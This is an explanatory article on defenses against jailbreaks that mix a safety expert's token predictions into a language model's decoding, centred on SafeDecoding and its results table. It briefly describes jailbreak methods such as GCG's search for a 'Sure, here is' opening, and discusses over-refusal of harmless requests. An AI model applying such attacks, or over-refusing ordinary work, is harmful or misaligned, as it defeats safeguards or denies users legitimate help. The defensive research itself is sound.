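# Jailbreak defenses that mix a safety expert's token predictions into a language model

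## How a model chooses its next word, and why the first words of a refusal matter

A large language model continues text one small piece at a time. The companies that turn such models into chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a burglary, but users have found many ways to word a prompt so that the assistant answers anyway. One family of defenses, most of them published since 2024, acts while the model is writing. At each step, or only at the first few, the defense uses a second set of predictions to adjust those of the model it protects (the target model). The second set may come from a safety expert, which is another model, or a fine-tuned copy of the target, that refuses harmful requests more readily. It may also come from the target model itself, running under different instructions. Either way, the adjustment is meant to make a refusal more likely.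 Because of how a model picks its words, changing just one or two of them can decide the whole answer.

### From scores to words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Breaking" may be a single token, or it may be two, "break" and "ing". Given the text so far, the model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit zᵢ the rule is

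pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a difference between two logits becomes a ratio between two probabilities: a lead of one point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as its rival, and a lead of three points about 20 times.

*Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (2024), a paper on one of these defenses, lists the top 18 candidates for the first token of a reply by Meta's open model Llama 2. Six of them are enough to show the pattern.

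| Rank | Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 10.22 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Hello | 9.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Hey | 8.45 | 0.044 |
| 4 | Hi | 8.41 | 0.042 |
| 5 | How | 8.27 | 0.036 |
| 15 | Sure | 6.84 | 0.009 |

The logit of "I" is about 3.4 higher than that of "Sure", so "I" is roughly 29 times as likely. Adding that difference to the logit of "Sure" would make the two equally likely. Defenses that work on logits adjust them in the same way, but to favor the refusal.

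The model still has to choose one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, which here is always "I". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which gives more varied text. But as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes, softmax gives every unsuitable token a little probability, and drawing from that long tail can make a text incoherent. Developers therefore cut the tail off. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 5, the first five rows of the table remain, "Sure" is excluded, and the probability of "I" rises from 0.26 to 0.54.

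Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p. The size of the set therefore depends on how concentrated the predictions are. A threshold of 0.4 would keep three tokens from the table, while 0.9 would keep all 18 on the paper's list and others, since those 18 add up to only 0.64. Most systems also have a temperature setting, and they divide all logits by it before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows it.

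Once the model has picked a token, it appends the token to the text and picks the next one based on the longer text. It has no plan outside this loop that commits it to a particular answer.

The predictions also depend on the system prompt, a passage of instructions that the operator of a chat assistant places ahead of the user's message. Llama 2's describes "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and forbids harmful content. With a different system prompt, the same model gives different logits for the same question. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) changes the model instead of the text. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used LoRA at rank 16 to make a safety expert out of the target model. At that rank, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs about 131,000 new numbers, while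 retraining it in full would mean adjusting 16.8 million.

### The attacks

A jailbreak, in the definition of Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, is a harmful request that gets past a model's refusal and draws out a harmful response. Researchers usually take the requests themselves from fixed lists, such as AdvBench or the 330 instructions of HEx-PHI, and then disguise or decorate them by some method of attack. Six names recur in the results:

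- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens, often gibberish to a human reader, that a gradient-guided search has found.
- AutoDAN breeds jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answers.
- DeepInception wraps the request in several layers of fiction.
- SAP30 is a ready-made collection of attack prompts, which its makers generated semi-automatically.
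- Template prompts are wrappers that people have shared online, with room for any request.

### "Sure" and "Sorry"

Xu and colleagues examined what such attacks do to the probabilities. In their opening example, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, receives a harmful request with a GCG string attached. "Sure" has the dominant probability for the first token, so greedy decoding would begin a compliant answer. But the refusal tokens "I", "Sorry" and "As" are still among the likely tokens further down the list. Refusals usually open with these tokens, as in "I cannot", "Sorry, I cannot" and "As an AI".

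"Sorry" still ranks near the top during the attack, ahead of almost the entire vocabulary. This rank is the informative part, since softmax gives every token some probability. The attack has pushed the refusal down a few places without removing it. Xu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model has an inherent awareness of the attack, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Because the token is already close to the top, a defense that works on probabilities only has to move it a little higher, not teach the model how to refuse in the middle of a conversation.

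Two of the three tokens, "I" and "As", are ambiguous because they can also begin helpful replies, such as "I can help with that". "Sorry" is much more likely to signal a refusal.

The first few tokens of a reply can determine the rest, mainly because the model chooses each new token based on the ones before it. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the most natural continuation in almost any text is an explanation of why not, and models learn this pattern from ordinary writing before any safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this on base models, which have had no safety training. They gave each model the HEx-PHI requests, with and without a set phrase that the reply had to begin with, and asked GPT-4 to judge the results. Without a set phrase, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B gave harmful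 answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When replies had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

Vague openings prevent fewer harmful answers than explicit ones, though. "I apologize" by itself left about 14% of the answers harmful in both models, while "I am unable" left 8.1% in Llama and 3.9% in Gemma. The experiment also used whole phrases, so it is stronger evidence for the effect of a refusal opening than for the effect of the single token "I". The difference between those effects is probably smaller in models with safety training, because they tend to open refusals with the same few phrases. Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". They call this concentration of safety training in the first few tokens shallow alignment, and *Beyond Surface Alignment*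 (2025) still attributes it to most current training methods.

Research on models' internal activity also suggests that the first words of a refusal matter. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of changes to this activity that would make a model refuse a jailbreak it had previously answered. They chose the changes by comparing only the predictions for the first output token, because generating a full response for every trial would have taken too much computation. In a Llama chat model, six changes on average were enough to restore the refusal.

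Attackers exploit the same mechanism to get harmful answers. GCG searches for a string that makes an opening like "Sure, here is" as likely as possible, rather than one that makes the model produce a complete harmful answer. It relies on the model to continue from that opening.

"Sure" remains a possible first word even when a model refuses. In the table above it has a probability of 0.009, which gives it about a 60% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent draws. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, in their original wording and with no jailbreak. For every request, at least one of the 100 replies contained no refusal phrase. A stricter judge, another language model with detailed scoring instructions, found a harmful answer for half of the requests. Some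 replies were incoherent or off topic, so neither result is an exact count of dangerous answers, but they show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. It depends heavily on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful.

The simplest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to search the response for common refusal phrases. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any string from a list that included "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an", and as a successful attack otherwise. This method takes almost no computation and always classifies the same response the same way, which helps explain its popularity. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of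 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses, while acknowledging that the method mistakes some refusals for successful attacks and some successful attacks for refusals.

Both errors are easy to produce. Suppose someone asks how to break into a house, and the model replies, "As an old burglar would tell you, start with the back door and bring these tools." This answer is harmful, but it contains "As an", a phrase on the list, so it counts as a refusal. If the model instead replies, "Burglary is a crime. If you have locked yourself out, call a locksmith," the answer doesn't help a burglar, but it contains no phrase on the list, so it counts as a successful attack.

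The second kind of error can greatly distort a measurement. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three models and judged the results in three ways. The mean attack success rate was 68.3% by phrase matching, 20.0% by a fine-tuned classifier and 26.8% by a language model given scoring instructions. The gap was widest for attacks that translate the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where the rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the language model. The researchers also looked at Vicuna's 50 selected replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which suggests that phrase matching was the judge in error. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also reports that phrase matching correlates poorly with human judgments.

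Because a model may neither refuse nor help, Xu and colleagues added a second measure. GPT-4 gives each response a harmful score from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), and the study reports the average. The two measures can disagree. Under the DeepInception attack, Llama 2 with a defense called Retokenization, which splits the words of the prompt into smaller tokens, had an ASR of 40% but a harmful score of only 1.16, so most of the responses counted as successful attacks must have been harmless. Guanaco, another open chat model, showed the opposite pattern when defended by SafeDecoding against the same attack, with an ASR of 2% but a harmful score of 2.54. Nearly all of its responses contained a refusal phrase, but many evidently contained harmful content as well.

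Judge models also make errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer automated judges with human labels on 400 responses. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one. It matched the human labels in 92.3% of cases but counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The study did not test the GPT-4 scale from 1 to 5.

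Some studies instead report a harmless rate (HLR), the share of responses that are harmless, so a higher value is better, unlike with ASR. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, had ChatGPT judge whether each response was harmful, based on both the request and the response. Subtracting HLR from 100% does not always give ASR. Zhao and colleagues define ASR as the share of additional harmful responses after a jailbreak. They report an HLR of 44% and an ASR of 41% for the undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct under one of their two jailbreak prompts, which leaves 15% of the responses in neither figure.

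A model that answered "Sorry, I cannot" to everything, even a request for a recipe, would get a perfect result on all three measures. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and researchers have to test for it separately with harmless prompts. The test matters because blocking attacks is not hard if over-refusal is ignored. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) presents a method that mixes the predictions of models with different vocabularies, and compares it with a crude defense that begins the reply with "I cannot comply with that request because". The crude defense blocked attacks about as well as the method's own low-compute setting, and the main difference between them was over-refusal.

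## Steering one model with another before jailbreak defense, 2021 to early 2024

A mixture of two models' predictions depends on the request, unlike a fixed refusal at the start of a reply, because both models read the request before predicting anything. Researchers developed formulas for such mixtures between 2021 and January 2024 to reduce toxic language, improve long passages of prose, make models follow instructions more closely and avoid fine-tuning large models directly. None of the four papers that introduced these methods tested a jailbreak. Their models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest, but later defenses reuse the formulas with small changes.

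### An expert and an anti-expert

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues whatever text it receives, and even an innocent opening can lead to abuse. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, tried to prevent this without retraining the model. They fine-tuned two further copies of GPT-2 on public comments that people had rated for toxicity. The expert learned from about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert from about 160,000 that at least half of the raters had. At each step all three models process the same text, and the method computes

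softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z stands for the logits of the target model, z⁺ for those of the expert and z⁻ for those of the anti-expert. The mixing weight α sets the strength of the correction. Because both helpers learned from internet comments, the subtraction largely cancels the style of such comments and leaves the difference in toxicity.

In the main experiment, the researchers used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with α set to 2. Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. It also gives perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model (here the larger GPT-2 XL). Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

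| Setup | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large with the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, helpers of 124 million parameters | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, helpers of 774 million parameters | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The non-toxic expert did little by itself, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two helpers. Small helpers worked about as well as large ones, though the text was somewhat less fluent. This result later made small safety experts look feasible. Generating a continuation took 0.19 seconds with the small pair and 0.33 seconds with the large pair, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 Large alone. Helpers trained on about 650 comments, which took roughly three minutes of fine-tuning, matched the strongest earlier method.

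Human raters saw a smaller improvement. On 120 of the prompts, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. They compared single continuations, most of which would have been harmless anyway, whereas the automatic measure uses the most toxic of 25. Liu and colleagues also warn that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups.

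A second experiment, on sentiment, showed a weakness of using subtraction alone. The researchers chose prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. When they used both a positive expert and a negative anti-expert, 36.4% of the new continuations were positive, compared with 4.4% when they used only the anti-expert. Moving predictions away from one kind of text does not necessarily move them toward its opposite. A defense that only subtracts harmful predictions may have the same problem, since plenty of text is neither harmful compliance nor a refusal.

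A negative α steers the model toward the anti-expert instead, and the paper acknowledges that someone could use this to generate hateful text.

### What the sum does to the probabilities

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. If Z is the sum in the softmax formula, then exp(zᵢ) = Z·pᵢ, and the same holds for the expert and the anti-expert with their own sums, Z⁺ and Z⁻. The exponential of the combined logit is therefore

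exp(zᵢ + α(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)) = exp(zᵢ) · (exp(zᵢ⁺) / exp(zᵢ⁻))^α = Z(Z⁺/Z⁻)^α · pᵢ(pᵢ⁺/pᵢ⁻)^α

The factor Z(Z⁺/Z⁻)^α is the same for every token, so it drops out when softmax divides by the new total. The new probability is proportional to

pᵢ · (pᵢ⁺/pᵢ⁻)^α

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the target model, under attack, favored "Sure". The numbers here are invented.

| Token | Target p | Expert p⁺ | Anti-expert p⁻ | p⁺/p⁻ | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
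|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.986 |
| Hello | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.010 |

At α = 1, multiplying the target's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.175, 1.4 and 0.1. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.675, gives the results in the table. "Hello" becomes less likely even though the two helpers give it the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Setting α = 2 squares the ratios to 0.0625, 49 and 1, which nearly eliminates "Sure".

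### Plausible tokens only

A ratio of two probabilities can be very large even when both are tiny. DExperts guards against this by applying top-k or top-p filtering to the target model's predictions before adding the correction. Tokens removed by the filter get a logit of minus infinity, so the correction cannot restore them.

The problem is worse when a method uses the ratio alone. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to improve long continuations of news, stories and Wikipedia articles, where greedy decoding repeats itself and sampling drifts off topic. Small models have these faults to a greater degree than large ones, so the researchers scored each token by

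log p_large − log p_small

"Contrastive Decoding: Open-ended Text Generation as Optimization" called its large model the expert and its small one the amateur, though neither had safety training. One pair was Meta's OPT models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. In an example where the correct continuation was "1961", the large model gave that token a probability of only 0.1 and gave considerable probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's strongly favored "1961".

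But the token with the highest score in that example was "NetMessage", which makes no sense there. The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both are practically zero, but the first is tens of thousands of times the second. A correct token can also score too low when the choice is easy. After "unic", both models gave about 0.99 to "orn", which completes "unicorn". Because they agreed, "orn" scored close to zero, below many bad tokens.

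Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility rule. The candidate set contains only tokens x for which

p_large(x) ≥ 0.1 · (probability of the large model's top token)

"NetMessage" falls far below the cutoff. After "unic", the cutoff is about 0.099 and all the other tokens share only 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate and is chosen regardless of its score. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL without the rule. MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000. With the rule, human raters preferred the method's text 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

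The same rule can hinder jailbreak defense by removing refusals. If an attack raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.92 and leaves "Sorry" at 0.05, the cutoff is 0.092, so the rule removes "Sorry" before the subtraction. Top-p at 0.9, the setting in the DExperts experiments, would also leave only "Sure". A defense therefore needs a candidate set that includes refusals but still excludes nonsense.

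The weak model's mistakes also have to resemble the large model's. When the researchers replaced the weak model with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, MAUVE dropped to 0.73 because the trigram model made different mistakes. Subtraction also hurt summarization, because a small summarizer's most likely choices are often good. In a defense that subtracts harmful predictions, those predictions likewise have to resemble what the target model would write if the attack succeeded.

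### One model, two instructions

The surest way to get similar mistakes is to take both sets of predictions from the same model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, ran an instruction-following model twice at each step, once with the real instruction and once with a distorted one, and took the most probable token of

softmax(z − ε·z̃)

where z̃ holds the logits under the distorted instruction and ε is the mixing weight, usually 0.3. They tried four distortions: deleting and shuffling words, leaving the instruction out, replacing it with random words, and adding the line "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked."

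The main test covered 119 unfamiliar tasks and was scored with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The "opposite" instruction gave all four models their best overall score, but the gains were only 1.1 to 1.4 points. An 11-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 46.0 to 47.4. The instructions that damaged answers most when the model followed them were also the most useful to subtract. Alpaca-7B, which was trained on different data, improved far more, from 23.6 to 31.4. But omitting the instruction raised its score to 31.2, so the "opposite" wording added almost nothing there. Scores fell on some tasks, with OpenSNI-7B dropping from 43.3 to 34.6 on word analogies.

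Instructive Decoding has no plausibility rule, but its small ε largely prevents very unlikely tokens from ranking first. The method ranks tokens by p/p̃^ε. At ε = 0.3, a token with the probabilities of "NetMessage" would score about 0.00003, while a token with a probability of 0.1 under both instructions would score about 0.2. At ε = 1, the two scores would be about 37,500 and 1. The small weight also keeps the likeliest token first when both sets of predictions agree, as in the "unicorn" case. In tests where the distorted prompt had no instruction, Kim and colleagues found stable results for ε between 0.1 and 0.4 and worse results above that. A few months later, *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used the same form of subtraction for safety, with a system prompt written to elicit harmful behavior.

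### Tuning by proxy

Alisa Liu, the first author of *DExperts*, returned to its formula in January 2024 with another use for it. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it at all if the developer keeps the weights private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model instead and add the resulting change in its logits to those of the large one:

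softmax(z_large + z_small, tuned − z_small, untuned)

This sum is DExperts with α = 1. It can be regrouped as z_small, tuned + (z_large − z_small, untuned), which adds the difference between a large and a small untuned model's logits to those of a small chat model. That difference is similar to the one used in Contrastive Decoding. The models can come from different families, but they must share a vocabulary so that their logits correspond to the same tokens.

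The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions of Llama 2 to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base versions. One test, ToxiGen, checks whether a model declines to continue a list of hateful statements about a group. The others measured arithmetic, answers to open-ended requests, and resistance to common misconceptions.

| Test, 70-billion model | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
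|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct arithmetic answers (GSM) | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Preferred to a reference answer (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Safe behavior transferred more completely than arithmetic. But the small chat model already scored 0.0% on ToxiGen alone, so the large model added nothing there. The large model did help with arithmetic, where the small chat model scored only 23.0%. This arrangement is attractive for a safety expert because the small model supplies the refusals while the large one keeps its ability.

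Proxy-tuning changed the top token at 24.6% of positions in ToxiGen and 17.3% in AlpacaFarm, and it had the most influence on the earliest tokens. But it worked less well when applied only to the first few tokens, because the base model then fell back into endless repetition. A target model already trained for chat should be less prone to repetition, so the result does not rule out brief interventions in a jailbreak defense.

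Liu and colleagues also varied α, the steering strength, from 0.2 to 2.0 on the questions about misconceptions. Higher values made the answers more truthful, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often. The equivalent problem in jailbreak defense is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests.

Running proxy-tuning's three models one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running the directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as long at 70 billion. Running them in parallel can remove most of the delay but requires more hardware. Limited access to logits is harder to overcome. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 showed only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply, so the researchers could test only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. In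 that test, proxy-tuning raised accuracy on recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### Multiplying and adding

All four methods add or subtract logits or log-probabilities, which multiplies or divides probabilities. SafeDecoding (Xu et al.) instead mixes the probabilities themselves, using p + α(p⁺ − p), where p is the original model's probability for a token and p⁺ is the safety expert's. For α between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average. The two kinds of mixing differ most when one model gives a token a probability near zero.

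If a target model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.0001, a safety expert gives it 0.90, and both give the rest to "Sure", averaging the probabilities puts "Sorry" at 0.45. Averaging the logits instead takes the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities for each token, then rescales. The square roots are about 0.0095 for "Sorry" and 0.316 for "Sure", so "Sorry" ends up at only 0.03. One confident model can therefore make a token likely when probabilities are averaged, but when logits are averaged, a model that nearly rules a token out can keep it unlikely.

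The same difference makes averaging logits better for suppressing a harmful opening. If the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and the expert gives it 0.0001, averaging the probabilities leaves it at 0.45, while averaging the logits cuts it to 0.03. Raising α above 1 in the probability formula strengthens the effect, but it makes the target's weight, 1 − α, negative, so some results can fall below zero. At α = 2, "Sure" would come out at about −0.90, so the method needs a further rule for negative values.

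With an anti-expert, logit mixing can make a token likely even when the target model gives it almost no probability. If the anti-expert gives "Sorry" the same 0.0001 as the target, the two numbers cancel in p · p⁺/p⁻, and "Sorry" ends up at 0.90, exactly as in the expert's own predictions. Proxy-tuning showed this effect in practice. After the small model had learned to put four hash signs before the final answer to an arithmetic problem, more than 99.7% of the steered large models' answers followed the format, although those tokens had been extremely unlikely before.

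Division also causes the "NetMessage" error. Subtracting the probabilities avoids it, because 3 × 10⁻⁹ minus 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ is still practically zero. But averaging can leave a high probability on a token when only the expert assigns it one, even if the token makes no sense as a continuation under the target model. In both cases, only tokens in the candidate set can benefit from the mixing.

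## SafeDecoding, February 2024: a fine-tuned copy guides the opening tokens

SafeDecoding combines the token probabilities of a target model and a safety expert to choose the first two tokens of a reply. The target model then writes the rest alone. The expert is a copy of the target model, briefly fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, released the method in February 2024 and published it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

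### Training on the target's own refusals

The training data start from 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, including theft, fraud, weapons and self-harm. Xu and colleagues avoided requests and wording similar to those in AdvBench because several of their later tests use that list. The target model answers each request twice, with random sampling so that the answers vary. GPT-4 checks whether each answer explicitly rejects the request, and only those that do become training examples, so there are at most 72. (The February version of the paper gave 32 requests in 16 categories, although it listed 18 categories and gave the same maximum of 72. The old count also appears on the researchers' March 2025 poster.)

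This procedure relies on the target refusing at least some plainly worded harmful requests, which Dolphin, an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2, rarely does. To get refusals from it, the researchers temporarily replaced its system prompt with one describing a model that "wants to reject user's requests".

The fine-tuning uses LoRA and goes through the examples twice, one at a time, so it makes at most 144 updates. Xu and colleagues report that this takes less than a minute for each of their models. Every example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, so the data contains no harmless requests from which the expert could learn when not to refuse.

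Xu and colleagues avoided public fine-tuning datasets, though these would have been easier to obtain, because training on them often changes a model's predictions considerably, especially for the first tokens of a reply. Suppose the target usually opens a refusal with "I", and a public dataset teaches the expert to open with "Unfortunately". The two models' lists of likely tokens would then have less in common. SafeDecoding chooses only from tokens on both lists, so it would have to include less likely tokens and might pick one that is ungrammatical or makes no sense. Training the expert on refusals in the target's own words keeps the lists similar. This reasoning is plausible, but Xu and colleagues report no comparison with an expert trained on public data, so the size of the problem is unclear.

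### Tokens that both models consider likely

At each step of the intervention, SafeDecoding ranks all tokens twice, once by the target's probabilities and once by the expert's. If Vₖ is the set of the target's k most likely tokens and Vₖ⁺ the set of the expert's, the candidate set is

Vₖ ∩ Vₖ⁺, for the smallest k at which this intersection has at least c tokens

The method therefore starts with k = 1 and extends both lists by one token at a time until they share at least c tokens. The main experiments set c to 5. The target's list is meant to supply good continuations for ordinary requests, and the expert's list is meant to supply safe ones for harmful requests.

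In this example, the prompt is a jailbreak, c = 2, and the numbers are invented. These are the three most likely first tokens in each model.

| Rank | Target model | Safety expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure (0.80) | I (0.75) |
| 2 | I (0.08) | Sorry (0.12) |
| 3 | Here (0.06) | Sure (0.05) |

At k = 1 the lists share no tokens. At k = 2 they share "I", and at k = 3 they share "I" and "Sure", which gives enough candidates. The expert ranks "Sorry" second, but it is not a candidate because it is not among the target's top three.

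SafeDecoding's rule uses ranks, so a refusal token that ranks second or third for the target can remain a candidate however probable the target makes "Sure", as long as the expert also ranks the refusal token highly. The plausibility rule in Contrastive Decoding, by contrast, can remove refusals when "Sure" is very likely.

The choice of c matters most when the attack has partly worked on the expert as well. If both models rank "Sure" first and c is 1, the search stops with "Sure" as the only candidate, so mixing the models' predictions cannot produce a refusal. A larger c forces the search to continue. Xu and colleagues also argue against setting c too low because a small candidate set can make replies less varied and less helpful.

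### Going beyond the expert

SafeDecoding then gives every candidate x the value

P(x) = p(x) + α(p⁺(x) − p(x))

where p is the target's probability and p⁺ the expert's. At α = 0 the value is the target's own probability, and at α = 1 it is the expert's. The main experiments use α = 3, which makes the formula 3p⁺ − 2p. This is no longer an average of the two models. It takes the change that fine-tuning made to each probability and applies it three times over.

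In the example, the two candidates get these values:

- "Sure": 0.80 + 3(0.05 − 0.80) = −1.45
- "I": 0.08 + 3(0.75 − 0.08) = 2.09

SafeDecoding therefore picks "I". It would have done so at a much lower α. The target's lead for "Sure" over "I" is 0.72, and the expert's is −0.70, since it prefers "I". If g and g⁺ stand for these two leads, the choice flips at

α = g / (g − g⁺) = 0.72 / 1.42 ≈ 0.51

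With an expert this likely to refuse, even α = 1 would be more than enough. A higher α helps when the expert is less likely to refuse. Suppose the attack has largely succeeded against the expert too, so that it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.25. The table compares the two cases.

| α | Firm expert: "Sure" | Firm expert: "I" | Hesitant expert: "Sure" | Hesitant expert: "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
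| 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −1.45 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

On its own, the hesitant expert would begin a compliant answer. But it gives "Sure" a lower probability than the target does, and "I" a higher one, and at α = 3 this is enough to give "I" the highest score. In general, at this setting the refusal token outscores "Sure" when the expert's lead of "Sure" over "I" is less than two-thirds of the target's. SafeDecoding can therefore refuse some jailbreak prompts that would succeed against each model alone.

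The same exaggeration can affect harmless requests. If the target gives "Sure" 0.50 and "I" 0.20, and the expert gives them 0.40 and 0.35, "Sure" is the more likely token in both models. At α = 3, however, the values are 0.20 and 0.65, so the reply begins with "I". Xu and colleagues expect both models to respond positively to a harmless request, so that sampling from the candidates still gives a helpful answer. That holds if their predictions are nearly the same, but a modest difference can change the opening even when the same token is most likely in both models.

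Since "I" can also open a helpful reply, SafeDecoding repeats the procedure for the second token, with "I" added to both models' input. If the target assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "can" and 0.30 to "cannot", while the expert assigns them 0.03 and 0.85, the values at α = 3 are −0.91 and 1.95. The reply now begins "I cannot", and the target continues from there.

Negative values are not valid probabilities. Xu and colleagues write that they normalize the candidates' values to sum to 1, but dividing by the sum can still leave negative values. In the first example, the sum is 0.64, so the results would be −2.27 and 3.27. Dividing by a negative sum also reverses the candidates' order. If the expert's first two tokens trade places, so that "Sorry" has 0.75 and "I" has 0.12, the candidates are still "Sure" and "I", but their values are −1.45 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, −1.25, gives 1.16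 and −0.16, which puts "Sure" ahead. An implementation can avoid both problems by replacing negative values with zero or a tiny positive number before rescaling. Greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues use for their main results, does not need rescaling because it can take the candidate with the highest value.

When the researchers varied the settings on Vicuna, attack success and harmful scores fell as α and c rose, then leveled off from about α = 3 and c = 7. They describe the method as insensitive to its settings above those levels. But their default of α = 3 is at the edge of the stable range and their default of c = 5 is below it, so a somewhat larger candidate set might have given slightly better protection. The leveling off at α = 3, well above the firm expert's 0.51, suggests that the real expert was often hesitant. They ran a similar test on the number of opening tokens and settled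 on two.

The researchers also replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. Attack success rose slightly as p increased, because sampling sometimes drew a harmful token that the formula had made less likely but not removed. The main results all used greedy decoding, which is probably the most favorable decoding method for SafeDecoding, whereas chat services often use sampling to get more varied replies.

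### Results on five models

All five target models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, the chat version of Llama 2, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the researchers took 50 requests from AdvBench and generated attack prompts for each. The template test paired each of 77 prompts shared online with two requests, for 154 combinations in total. The table gives the attack success rate before and after adding SafeDecoding. The last two rows cover undisguised harmful requests.

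| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 98% → 18% | 90% → 8% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 82% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 72% → 6% | 72% → 12% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 96% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 16% | 88% → 7% | 89% → 65% |
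| Templates | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 59% → 4% | 62% → 8% | 89% → 44% |
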